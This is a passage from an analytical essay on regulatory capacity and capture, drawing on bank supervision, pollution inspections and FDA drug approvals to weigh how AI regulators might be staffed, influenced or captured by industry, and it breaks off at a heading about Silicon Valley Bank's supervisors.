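A budget increase is useful only if the extra staff change what firms do. Banking provides some encouraging evidence, but simply comparing heavily and lightly supervised banks would be misleading, because the Federal Reserve's supervisors spend two to three times as many hours on the banks they rate worst as on those they rate highly. The most heavily supervised banks would therefore look risky even if supervision worked.

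Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this by using the Federal Reserve's district boundaries, which have stayed the same since 1913 while the banks have changed. Each of the twelve Reserve Banks supervises the banking groups headquartered in its district. At the end of 2014, the largest group in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank that would be unimportant in one district can therefore be among the most important in another.

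According to confidential time sheets from 2006 to 2014, the top five or so banks in a district received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict. The researchers then matched each top bank with two similar banks that were not at the top of their own districts, and compared them from 1991 to 2014. On average, the top banks ranked about fourth in their district and their matches about eleventh.

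The share of loans that borrowers had stopped repaying was roughly 15 to 25% lower at the top banks. Their earnings fluctuated 60% as much as those of their matches, and the difference was greatest in downturns, when bank failures do the most harm. The top banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours go with a 9 to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings, which protects a bank about as much as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital.

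This is good evidence, though it has limits. Top banks may differ from their matches in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a stronger hold on their local market. Outright failures were too rare to study. The study excludes the very largest banks because they have no match, so the results cover only banking groups with less than about $100 billion in assets. The researchers did not observe how supervisors spent their hours, but they suggest that supervisors' attention gives a bank's own risk managers more influence relative to colleagues who want quick profits.

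An experiment in Gujarat was less encouraging. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution board on a sample of 960 heavily polluting plants. They randomly assigned 481 to extra inspections and left the other 479 on the usual schedule. Each plant in the first group was to get a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The board's own teams made the visits, whereas an experiment in the same state published in 2013 studied private auditors.

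The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections and turned up more violations. But compliance rose only slightly and average pollution hardly fell, apparently because the board had already been visiting the worst plants. When inspectors chose where to go, they visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The experiment required the board to assign the additional inspections at random, and inspectors found fewer extreme violators on those visits.

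Duflo and colleagues used the results to estimate a model of how the board picks its targets. In simulations, inspections of targets the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This threefold difference depends on the model, whereas the small effect of random inspections comes directly from the experiment. The researchers also found that the board had poor information about pollution, despite its good targeting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

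The two sets of results are compatible because bank supervisors gave the additional attention to the firms they considered most important, while many of the additional visits in Gujarat went to plants where an inspector had little to correct. Bank supervisors also meet managers regularly, set deadlines for fixing problems, and can move from a private warning to fines or limits on growth, whereas the Gujarat teams made separate visits. The Gujarat board's strongest penalties, such as closing a plant, were so costly that it had to use them selectively. Part of the difference in results may also come from the methods, since random assignment rules out hidden differences between firms better than matching does.

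How much new staff help AI regulators therefore depends on which agency they join. National authorities in the EU will have to choose which of very many companies to inspect, much as the Gujarat board does, so random checks alone would probably achieve little beyond measuring how often firms break the rules. The AI Office has only a few known developers to watch, but it needs to know which of their statements to doubt. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a letter in which three campaign groups and several researchers point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a developer used and what its safety tests showed.

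More hours also help only if officials act on what they find. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had identified many of its weaknesses before it collapsed in 2023.

### Whether AI tools can replace staff

AI may let a small agency do far more than its staff could alone. A program can check every report a developer files for contradictions with earlier ones, and it can run safety tests overnight. The Gujarat results suggest that the greatest gain would come from better targeting, because inspectors could then focus on the cases most likely to be serious. Huber and McCarty's model implies that legislators could steer an agency more easily if the tools also made its work less error-prone.

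Software can replace only part of an agency's capacity. It cannot give Britain's AI Security Institute the right to demand a model, or extend the AI Act to cover pre-release testing. Companies can use the same tools to produce longer filings and more elaborate legal objections, and they can usually afford more computing power. The agency still needs people who can tell when the software is wrong and defend a decision in court.

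An agency would also have to decide whose AI to use. The most capable models come from the companies it supervises, and a model that helps test a newer one may share its flaws and so miss them. Officials could guard against this by comparing results from several developers' models and checking a sample by hand, which again takes skilled staff.

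## How an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates

More inspectors help only if their managers let them act on what they find. When an agency has the means to enforce a law and still goes easy on firms, critics usually say that the industry has captured it. The idea goes back at least to 1892, when Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision, though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would increasingly take the railways' view as it aged. The letter is evidence only of what one interested lawyer expected, but, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) note in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that railways controlled the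 commission.

### From a suspicion to a test

In 1955, the political scientist Marver Bernstein turned Olney's prediction into a theory that regulatory commissions go through a life cycle. Public anger creates an agency, which starts out with zeal. Then the public loses interest while the firms stay interested, so the ageing agency deals mostly with the firms and ends up protecting them, even without bribery.

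George Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation from the start, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. His examples included occupational licences, which keep newcomers out of a trade. His argument depends on who has enough at stake to fight over a rule. If a rule adds $2 a year to the bills of ten million customers and four firms share the $20 million equally, each firm gains $5 million. That is easily enough to pay for lobbyists, but no customer will spend a day in the capital to save $2.

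Stigler also proposed detecting capture by finding out who gains from a rule and inferring that lawmakers meant it for them. The economist Roger Noll objected that this search will always find someone, because every regulation moves money from somebody to somebody else. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an American limit on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large mills had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and one economist presumed that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may have been right, but the rule could also have lasted because American laws are hard to change or because the public liked it.

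Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for a claim of capture. The accuser must say what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute it. There must be evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted. The industry must also have intended this shift and done enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The public interest is difficult to define in AI regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, who between them named 14 different goals that regulation should serve. In ProMarket, an online economics publication, Carpenter suggested using the statutes that Congress has passed as the measure of the public interest, which amounts to judging an agency against its mandate. However, an agency that faithfully carries out a law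 the industry wrote would pass this test.

An agency might require six weeks of safety testing and, after a year of meetings with developers, cut this to four. If the developers had asked for the cut and the agency had refused, that would have been only lobbying. If they produced data showing that the last two weeks never uncovered a fault, and the agency repeated the tests and agreed, it was honest agreement, even though the industry got what it asked for. If the agency dropped the last two weeks because it had nobody to supervise them, it lacked capacity. If the developers knew that late tests did find faults, withheld those results and pressed a minister until the agency gave in, it was capture. In the last three cases, an outsider would see the same shorter test and satisfied developers.

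Few historical cases pass all three parts of the test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could enter the American market, probably comes closest. A Justice Department official told Congress in 1975 that such agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the firms they regulated. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss say that proof that the airlines deliberately brought this about is hard to find. They accept that such a strict test will miss some real capture, because firms do not usually leave historians a record of their efforts. A legislature deciding whether to restrict private meetings could reasonably act on weaker evidence than this test requires.

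### Weak, strong and corrosive capture

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than with none, and strong if the public would do better to abolish or completely replace it. For example, a rule might prevent $100 million of harm a year and cost firms and their customers $40 million, a net gain of $60 million. If industry pressure weakens the rule until it prevents only $60 million of harm at the same cost, the gain shrinks to $20 million, but the rule is still worth having. If it prevents only $30 million, the public loses $10 million a year by keeping it.

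Bernstein and Stigler worried mainly about agencies that shielded established firms from competitors. In the closing chapter of their book, Moss and Carpenter find that view "increasingly difficult to reconcile with the world as it is", partly because health, safety and environmental agencies now deal with many industries at once. The complaint today is more often that firms have weakened a rule or kept it from being enforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. This kind of capture calls for a different remedy, because abolishing a rule that firms have already undermined would give them the rest of what they wanted. When corrosive capture is strong, the agency needs to be replaced.

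### Jobs in industry

The most familiar suspected cause is the revolving door, the movement of people between an agency and the firms it oversees. An official who hopes for a job in industry can weaken enforcement by going easy on firms that might hire her, but she can also strengthen it by winning difficult cases to show them how good she is.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, compared these possibilities at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. deHaan and colleagues followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. IR Magazine described the three measures of toughness in an early version: the share of losses collected as damages, the likelihood of criminal proceedings, and the likelihood that the SEC named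 the chief executive as a defendant. All three were higher when the SEC's lawyer later joined a law firm that defends clients against the SEC. The overall result favours the idea that lawyers advertise their skill, although there was also some evidence of favours to future employers.

This finding counts against the simple view that the revolving door makes regulators lenient, but the study covers only cases that the SEC brought, so a lawyer who helped a future employer by letting an investigation lapse would not be in the data. Able lawyers probably also win more and get better job offers, so the prospect of a job may not have made anyone tougher. Michael Smallberg, a critic of the revolving door, told The New York Times that he did not dispute the study's findings but doubted that any single study could track every effect. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still called the research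 on SEC staff inconclusive.

Losing staff to industry can hurt an agency even if no one's loyalties change. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used published CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them leave for the private sector during booms. Agencies therefore lose experienced staff when banks are growing and may be making the loans that later go bad.

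In AI, politicians and their aides have moved into the industry, as well as regulators. Cédric O, once France's minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French developer Mistral, and lobbied for a provision of the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it from some duties. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, went to Microsoft, later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. In January 2026 George Osborne, a former British finance minister, started work at OpenAI. He had left government almost ten years earlier, so his case is little evidence of favours in office, though he does bring contacts. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, counted ten cases of the revolving door in 100 news articles: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, officials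 still had a financial stake in a company while in office.

Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much this matters. Some saw no major problem yet. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when nearly all experts either had ties to the industry or wanted them. If that is right, an agency that refuses to hire from AI companies will have trouble finding anyone who understands the models.

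### Money, threats and the choice of regulator

Companies' campaign donations go to politicians, so they influence agencies indirectly. A legislator who depends on an industry's donors can cut the agency's budget or call its head to a hostile hearing. Some economists model this influence as a threat rather than a purchase. In their models, the official would like to enforce the law but knows that the firm can afford a long political or legal fight.

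American AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Other legislators could infer that sponsoring a similar bill might make them targets too. The industry is divided, though, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

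Lobbying has grown too. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. One of their interviewees said that 77% of the European Commission's registered high-level meetings on AI that year were with industry. These shares measure access, and they would also be high if officials were questioning companies closely before writing rules for them.

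A firm can also threaten to leave. An American bank can change its main regulator by changing its charter, the legal document that sets it up as a state or national bank. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision after its previous supervisors began to look harder at its property valuations and criticised one of its riskier kinds of loan. A frontier developer can't pick its regulator in Europe that way, because the AI Act applies regardless of where a company has its headquarters. But it can withhold a product from European customers and let them complain to their governments.

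### Information and outlook

A regulator that knows less than the companies it regulates has to ask them for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, chiefly the dominant technology firms, which have a stake in the advice they give. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned this kind of influence more often than lobbying. They named agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials discuss at all) in 15 of the 17 interviews and direct advocacy in 13.

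Companies can influence regulators without lying. One expert said that developers steer attention towards the text and pictures their models produce and away from military or police uses. Another, who had worked for Congress, said that companies prefer to argue about technical details. The expert compared this to disputing strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, an argument the outsider always loses. Companies also publish their own safety policies, which legislators find first when they look for a model to copy. Wei and colleagues add that the result may be good, since developers know things about safety that officials need to learn. Industry can gain similar influence by filling in missing technical standards.

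In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak describes how officials come to share the industry's outlook, which he calls cultural capture. He traces it to identity, status and relationships. People more easily accept a view from someone they regard as one of their own, look up to, or see every week. ProMarket gives the example of SEC lawyers, who constantly meet the lawyers who defend companies and hardly ever meet those who sue companies on behalf of investors, so they may pick up the defenders' hostility to such suits.

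The best-known inside account comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks. After the 2008 crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. Beim interviewed about two dozen people, mostly staff, and reported in 2009 that many were afraid to contradict their superiors. Findings passed through so many rounds of consensus that little remained of them. Examiners deferred to the banks, partly because they depended on bankers' goodwill for information, and one person told Beim that the signs of capture appeared within weeks of starting the job. Beim's interviewees were looking back after a disaster, when people wanted an explanation. Against this, Hirtle and colleagues found that banks that got more of the Federal Reserve's attention were safer. Working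 closely with a bank probably teaches an examiner a lot but also makes her more reluctant to offend it.

Carpenter and Moss count a shared outlook as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately set out to create it. Much of what Beim found would not meet that definition. An examiner who has simply grown fond of the bank staff she works near may be drifting from her mandate, but the bank has not captured her in this sense. A ban on later jobs in banking would do little to prevent that drift.

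Status came up in seven of the interviews with AI experts. These experts described politicians who wanted to be seen with a famous chief executive, and executives who dismissed outside experts as people who had never built anything. None of them thought officials had come to identify with the AI industry as Kwak believes they did with the finance industry.

### One bank, two examiners

It is hard to establish whether an agency is lenient, because the firms it treats gently may simply be good firms. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by studying American banks with state charters. Each of these banks has two supervisors, one from its state and one federal (either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation). Under rules that followed a 1994 law, the two take turns to examine the bank, every 12 or 18 months depending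 on its size. Because the turns follow a fixed schedule regardless of the bank's condition, if one supervisor regularly gives the same bank worse ratings than the other, the difference comes from the supervisors.

Examiners rate banks from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble), and only banks rated 1 or 2 take part in the rotation. In data from 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so they undid some of the federal strictness. Federal and state ratings differed most on a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. Under federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital, while their lending grew as fast as before.

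The tougher examiner is not necessarily the better one, but states with a wide gap in toughness between the two examiners had more bank failures, and their banks were slower to repay bailout money from the financial crisis. For a single bank, a gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40% higher chance of severe distress later. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim that leniency caused all this, since lenient supervisors were not assigned to states at random.

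Agarwal and colleagues then tested several reasons for the leniency. Concern for the local economy had the most support, since state examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high. Shortages of money and skilled staff also mattered. They found no support for corruption, in which they included the revolving door. However, their 2012 draft still listed capture by the industry as a partial explanation. The evidence for the gap in ratings is solid, but the evidence for what caused it is weaker.

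If the later version is right, a state official who spares a weak bank to protect local jobs serves the bank's interests, even though the bank did nothing to influence the decision. A government that hopes for data centres or wants a national champion in AI could go easy on developers for similar reasons, and critics who looked only for lobbying would miss it.

### What the AI studies can establish

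Nobody has a comparable experiment for AI. Wei and colleagues held their interviews in January and February 2024, before any authority in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose models. They invited people with varied backgrounds and views, none of whom then worked for a developer of such models. Because much influence happens in private, interviews can reveal channels that no public register records, such as dinners, or government posts that companies help to pay for. However, the interviewees worked from a list of mechanisms that the interviewer gave them, and a count such as 15 out of 17 shows how many thought a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Most of them did not think that American AI policy was captured, but they feared a future with weak rules or none.

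Birhane and colleagues, who are much more alarmed, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to the hyping of technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had compiled on capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act. The team found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

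Such numbers depend heavily on which articles are chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the Reuters set. The numbers also depend on the readers' judgement. Two people read each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had no mechanism in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on.

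The list also covers much more than capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Two of the most common entries are disregard for existing laws and self-serving interpretations of them. A company that ignores copyright law may be exploiting a weak regulator, but that alone doesn't mean the regulator is acting in the company's interest. Birhane and colleagues write that they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The plain-language summary on their laboratory's website makes the stronger claim that the companies' control of regulation is a significant threat to the rule of law. Their catalogue is useful as a list of things to investigate, but it doesn't show how many of the 249 attempts succeeded.

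The three-part test can be applied to one of their examples. They say the European Commission uncritically took up the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act, and in 2026 the EU did postpone the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Policy moved towards what companies had asked for, so the second part is met. The first is in dispute, because supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards firms needed were not ready. On the third, companies certainly lobbied, but several national governments wanted relief for their own reasons. Besides, the EU's legislators changed the mandate themselves, so this was not a case of an agency drifting from it. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected bodies is less likely to count as capture than an agency's quiet failure to enforce.

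### Whether licensing would protect the largest developers

Stigler's original worry, that established firms use regulation to keep out competitors, also applies to proposals to license AI. If an application costs $5 million, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but half for one that takes in $10 million. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recommended a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, many critics concluded that he wanted to keep smaller rivals out.

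But the same companies also fight a good deal of regulation. OpenAI was lobbying in Europe around that time to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator and warns that it could be captured, but acknowledges that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned competition. One thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Another said that developers had no reason to want such barriers yet because they had not turned their models into a successful business, though that argument no longer holds.

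A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer the kind that costs its rivals more. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large firms may want the law to require what they already do, so that they pay nothing extra and their competitors have to catch up. The clauses a company supports are therefore more informative than whether it is for or against "regulation". The clauses also determine how much a law burdens small firms. California's SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its penalties, and a licence required only for frontier models would fall on companies that can already afford enormous training runs. But if the licensing threshold stayed fixed while training became cheaper, the requirement could extend to smaller companies.

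Some opponents of regulation accuse agencies of capture. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies and investors are sincere when they use this charge against rules that would cost them money. Carpenter and Moss describe an older habit among economists of claiming that regulation is captured and immediately calling for its abolition. The claim supports abolition only if capture is strong, meaning that the public would be better off with no rule at all. People who claim capture rarely make this comparison, which would require estimating how much harm a licensing agency under some industry influence would still prevent, compared with letting developers decide alone.

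Groups other than developers might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists schools, universities, healthcare, finance, lawyers and the media among the groups whose income AI could threaten. These groups would mostly want the agency to be stricter. If a medical association persuaded the agency to keep a safe diagnostic program off the market, that would also be capture, and patients would be worse off.

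## What an agency itself stands to lose

A regulator can drift from its mandate even if no company tries to influence it, because its officials want to protect their careers and the agency's standing. An official who approves a dangerous drug may have to explain herself to Congress in front of the victims' families, but if she keeps a good drug off the market, most of the people it would have saved never learn that it existed. Officials who approve drugs therefore have a reason to be more cautious than the law requires. Bank supervisors often feel the opposite pressure, to leave a troubled bank alone.

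### Two errors and one rule

An agency with imperfect evidence can't eliminate both wrongful approvals, which let harmful products through, and wrongful refusals, which keep good ones out. If it demands more proof, it will stop more harmful products but also more good ones.

Suppose officials believe that a product is good with probability p. A wrongful approval costs them w1 and a wrongful refusal costs them w2, whether in blame, guilt or anything else they care about. If they approve, their expected cost is (1 − p)w1, because the product is harmful with probability 1 − p. If they refuse, it is pw2. Approval is the better choice when (1 − p)w1 is less than pw2, which rearranges to

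p > w1/(w1 + w2).

An agency that fears wrongful approval and wrongful refusal equally approves a product if it is more than 50% likely to be good. An agency that fears wrongful approval four times as much as wrongful refusal requires 80%. If 100 products each have a 70% chance of being good, the first agency approves them all, giving the public about 70 good products and 30 harmful ones, while the second refuses them all.

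A threshold of 0.8 may be right if a harmful product does four times as much damage as the loss of a good one. The agency has drifted only if its weights differ from those its mandate implies. If the law treats wrongful approval as twice as bad as wrongful rejection, the threshold should be about 0.67, and an agency that insists on 0.8 wrongly rejects products that fall between the two thresholds. This kind of bias is represented by b in the model of delegation.

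A cautious official rarely has to refuse approval. She can ask for another study, which reduces her uncertainty and makes a mistake less likely, but patients bear most of the harm from the delay.

### Thalidomide and the cost of caution

Until 1962, an American company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the FDA a month earlier, thought the safety evidence was thin and kept returning the application as incomplete, although the company complained to her superiors. Late in 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide but only a few in the United States, where Merrell had given samples to doctors.

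President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. In October 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and stopped drugs from being approved by default. The FDA's most celebrated achievement was refusing to approve a drug. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the FDA had approved but none, as far as he could find, on its failure to approve one.

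The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had cost patients more than it saved them. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman estimated how many would have appeared without the law and what they would have been worth to patients. He compared this loss with the money the law might have saved people on useless drugs, but found little sign of such a saving. He estimated that the law was like a tax of several percent on drug purchases.

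Critics replied that counting drugs treats a useless pill as equal to a cure, so part of the fall may have been what Congress wanted. Peltzman also attributed the whole unexplained fall to the law, although drug research was becoming less productive elsewhere too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain during the 1960s. Their comparison suggests that American regulation did real damage to innovation, though less than Peltzman thought.

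Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) explains the FDA's behaviour by its concern for its reputation. The agency's authority over companies depends on doctors, scientists, politicians and patients believing that it is competent and protects the public. An approval is hard to undo because withdrawing a drug means admitting an error to all of these groups, whereas an agency that delays can still decide either way.

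Concern for its reputation does not always make an agency more cautious. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, which drew attention to the people harmed by waiting. Carpenter found in 2002 that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with well-funded patient groups and more press coverage. In the terms of the rule, such groups raise w2.

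Whether the FDA is too cautious depends on the disease. It can do harm by approving an ineffective drug or by rejecting an effective one. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what risk of the first error would minimise the total harm from both. They put it at about 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, but between 1% and 2% for prostate cancer. The usual standard for a trial is 2.5%. By their estimates, a single standard makes the FDA far too strict about the deadliest diseases and slightly too lenient about some others.

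### Fees and deadlines

In 1992, Congress responded to complaints about delay by letting the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and the agency promised in return to decide most applications within fixed times. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts that Congress shortened the standard period to 10 months in 1997, kept six months for priority drugs, and faced objections that the FDA would come to depend on the industry's money. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, although no law compels the agency to meet its deadlines.

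Companies and Congress can easily count an agency's missed deadlines, but any harm from a hasty decision may not be visible for years. In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drug approvals bunched in the weeks before a review deadline. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. The deadline approvals had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a severe label warning. The withdrawal estimate was very imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn, with a plausible range from 1.3 to almost 28.

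FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the differences were no longer statistically significant after the errors were corrected. Carpenter and colleagues revised their data but stood by their conclusion. In 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter and three other political scientists, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The later study makes it harder to dismiss the result as a data error, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and part of the pattern may arise because difficult applications take longer.

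The 2008 study proposed relying more on staff and less on deadlines, Psychiatric Times reported. Additional reviewers can reduce delay without forcing anyone to decide before they are ready. A deadline alone increases the pressure on officials not to wait, which makes them more willing to approve a drug but gives them no new information about it.

### How aducanumab won approval

The FDA's most disputed recent approval was for aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, which removes the protein amyloid from the brain.

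In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. In October it announced that a fuller set of data had led to a different conclusion. In one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. FDA staff worked closely with the company to interpret the results, and they presented a joint briefing document to the agency's outside advisers.

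When the advisers met in November 2020, ten said the successful trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, one was uncertain and none said it could. The FDA's own statistical reviewer also thought the evidence inadequate. But no new type of Alzheimer's drug had reached American patients since 2003, and patients and their families pleaded for this one.

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab by a different route, called accelerated approval, which requires only an effect on something "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, in this case the removal of amyloid. The agency had told its advisers that it was not relying on amyloid in that way, so they had not voted on the question. Three of them resigned. About four in ten patients on the high dose had developed swelling or bleeding in the brain, mostly without symptoms. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a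 year.

In April 2022, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm only in clinical trials. That December, investigators for two House committees reported that the FDA and Biogen had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in one year. They called the FDA's approval process "rife with irregularities". Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

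So much private contact could point to capture, but sympathy for patients without a good alternative would have pushed officials in the same direction. If they believed that refusing a useful drug was three times as bad as approving a useless one, the rule would have let them approve at any probability above 0.25 that the drug worked. The case for amyloid also had some basis, since two later drugs that remove it modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials. The clearest fault was in the procedure, because the agency failed to convince its advisers by one standard and then switched to an easier one without asking them about it.

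### Political pressure on the FDA since 2025

In April 2025 the US government cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. It said it had spared the staff who review drugs, but reviewers also depend on colleagues who organise meetings, handle documents and write policy. The drug centre had at least four permanent or acting heads that year. An official who expects a new boss within months has less reason to make a decision that only a long-serving boss would defend.

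In June 2025 the agency announced vouchers that promise certain companies a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. It awards them for drugs that serve "national priorities", which can include low prices and US manufacturing. In November it gave vouchers to obesity drugs from Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk on the day the White House announced price agreements with both companies. A reviewer with doubts about such a drug would have to delay something the president had already presented as a success. Fast reviews may well help patients, but it is too early to judge the results because safety problems take years to appear.

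Political appointees can also push towards refusal. In February 2026 the FDA declined to review Moderna's application for a flu vaccine made with mRNA, a technology that several of the administration's health officials distrust. It reversed its decision about a week later. How much a reviewer stands to lose from an error now depends partly on whose product she is reviewing.

### Why bank supervisors wait

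The usual complaint about bank regulators is forbearance, the choice not to act on a problem they have found. A bank already has permission to operate, so supervisors must act to stop it and then defend their decision. A public penalty can frighten depositors and cause the failure it was meant to prevent. If officials wait, the bank may recover, or it may fail after they have changed jobs.

The approval rule can describe this too. If an official loses 1 by acting against a sound bank and 4 by leaving an unsound one alone, she should act once the probability that the bank is unsound passes 0.2. But if she thinks an unsound bank has only a one-in-four chance of failing while she is still in the job, her expected loss from leaving it alone falls to 1, and she waits until the probability that the bank is unsound reaches 0.5.

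Forbearance is sometimes wise, since some weak banks recover, but it can also be very expensive. In the 1980s American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open, and many made riskier loans, hoping to win back their losses. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress ordered supervisors to intervene whenever a bank's capital falls below set levels.

### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

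Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors in California, passed the capital test until shortly before it failed. It had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, but accounting rules let it leave most of those losses out of its reported capital. Most of its deposits exceeded the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

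The bank grew from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the summary of its April 2023 review, examiners found deficiencies in how the bank managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They did not issue a formal finding, which obliges a bank to fix the problem, until November 2022. While the bank was growing fastest, they rated it satisfactory overall and rated its liquidity, its ability to pay out cash on demand, as strong.

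A larger and more experienced team took over in 2021, after the bank passed $100 billion in assets. That autumn the team found basic weaknesses in the bank's plans for a loss of deposits and considered a downgrade. But the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before, and officials decided they needed more evidence and postponed the rating. In May 2022 examiners told the bank that its board, risk management and internal audit were inadequate, and in August they downgraded it.

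By then the bank was also failing its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. At the end of August 2022 it was about $18 billion short of what it would need to last 30 days, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. This apparently broke a rule that had applied to the bank since July. Managers called the gap an "operational shortfall", and supervisors accepted the description. In October the managers changed the test's assumptions, which cut the cash requirement by about $13 billion without raising any cash. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to look into it the following year.

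The August downgrade created a presumption that officials would take informal enforcement action through an agreement with the bank. They were still drafting the agreement almost seven months later. In January 2023 staff planned another downgrade, for interest rate risk. In February, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, they discussed rising rates with the Board and referred to the bank by name. On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that day, with 31 of the Federal Reserve's findings still open.

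### Why they did not escalate

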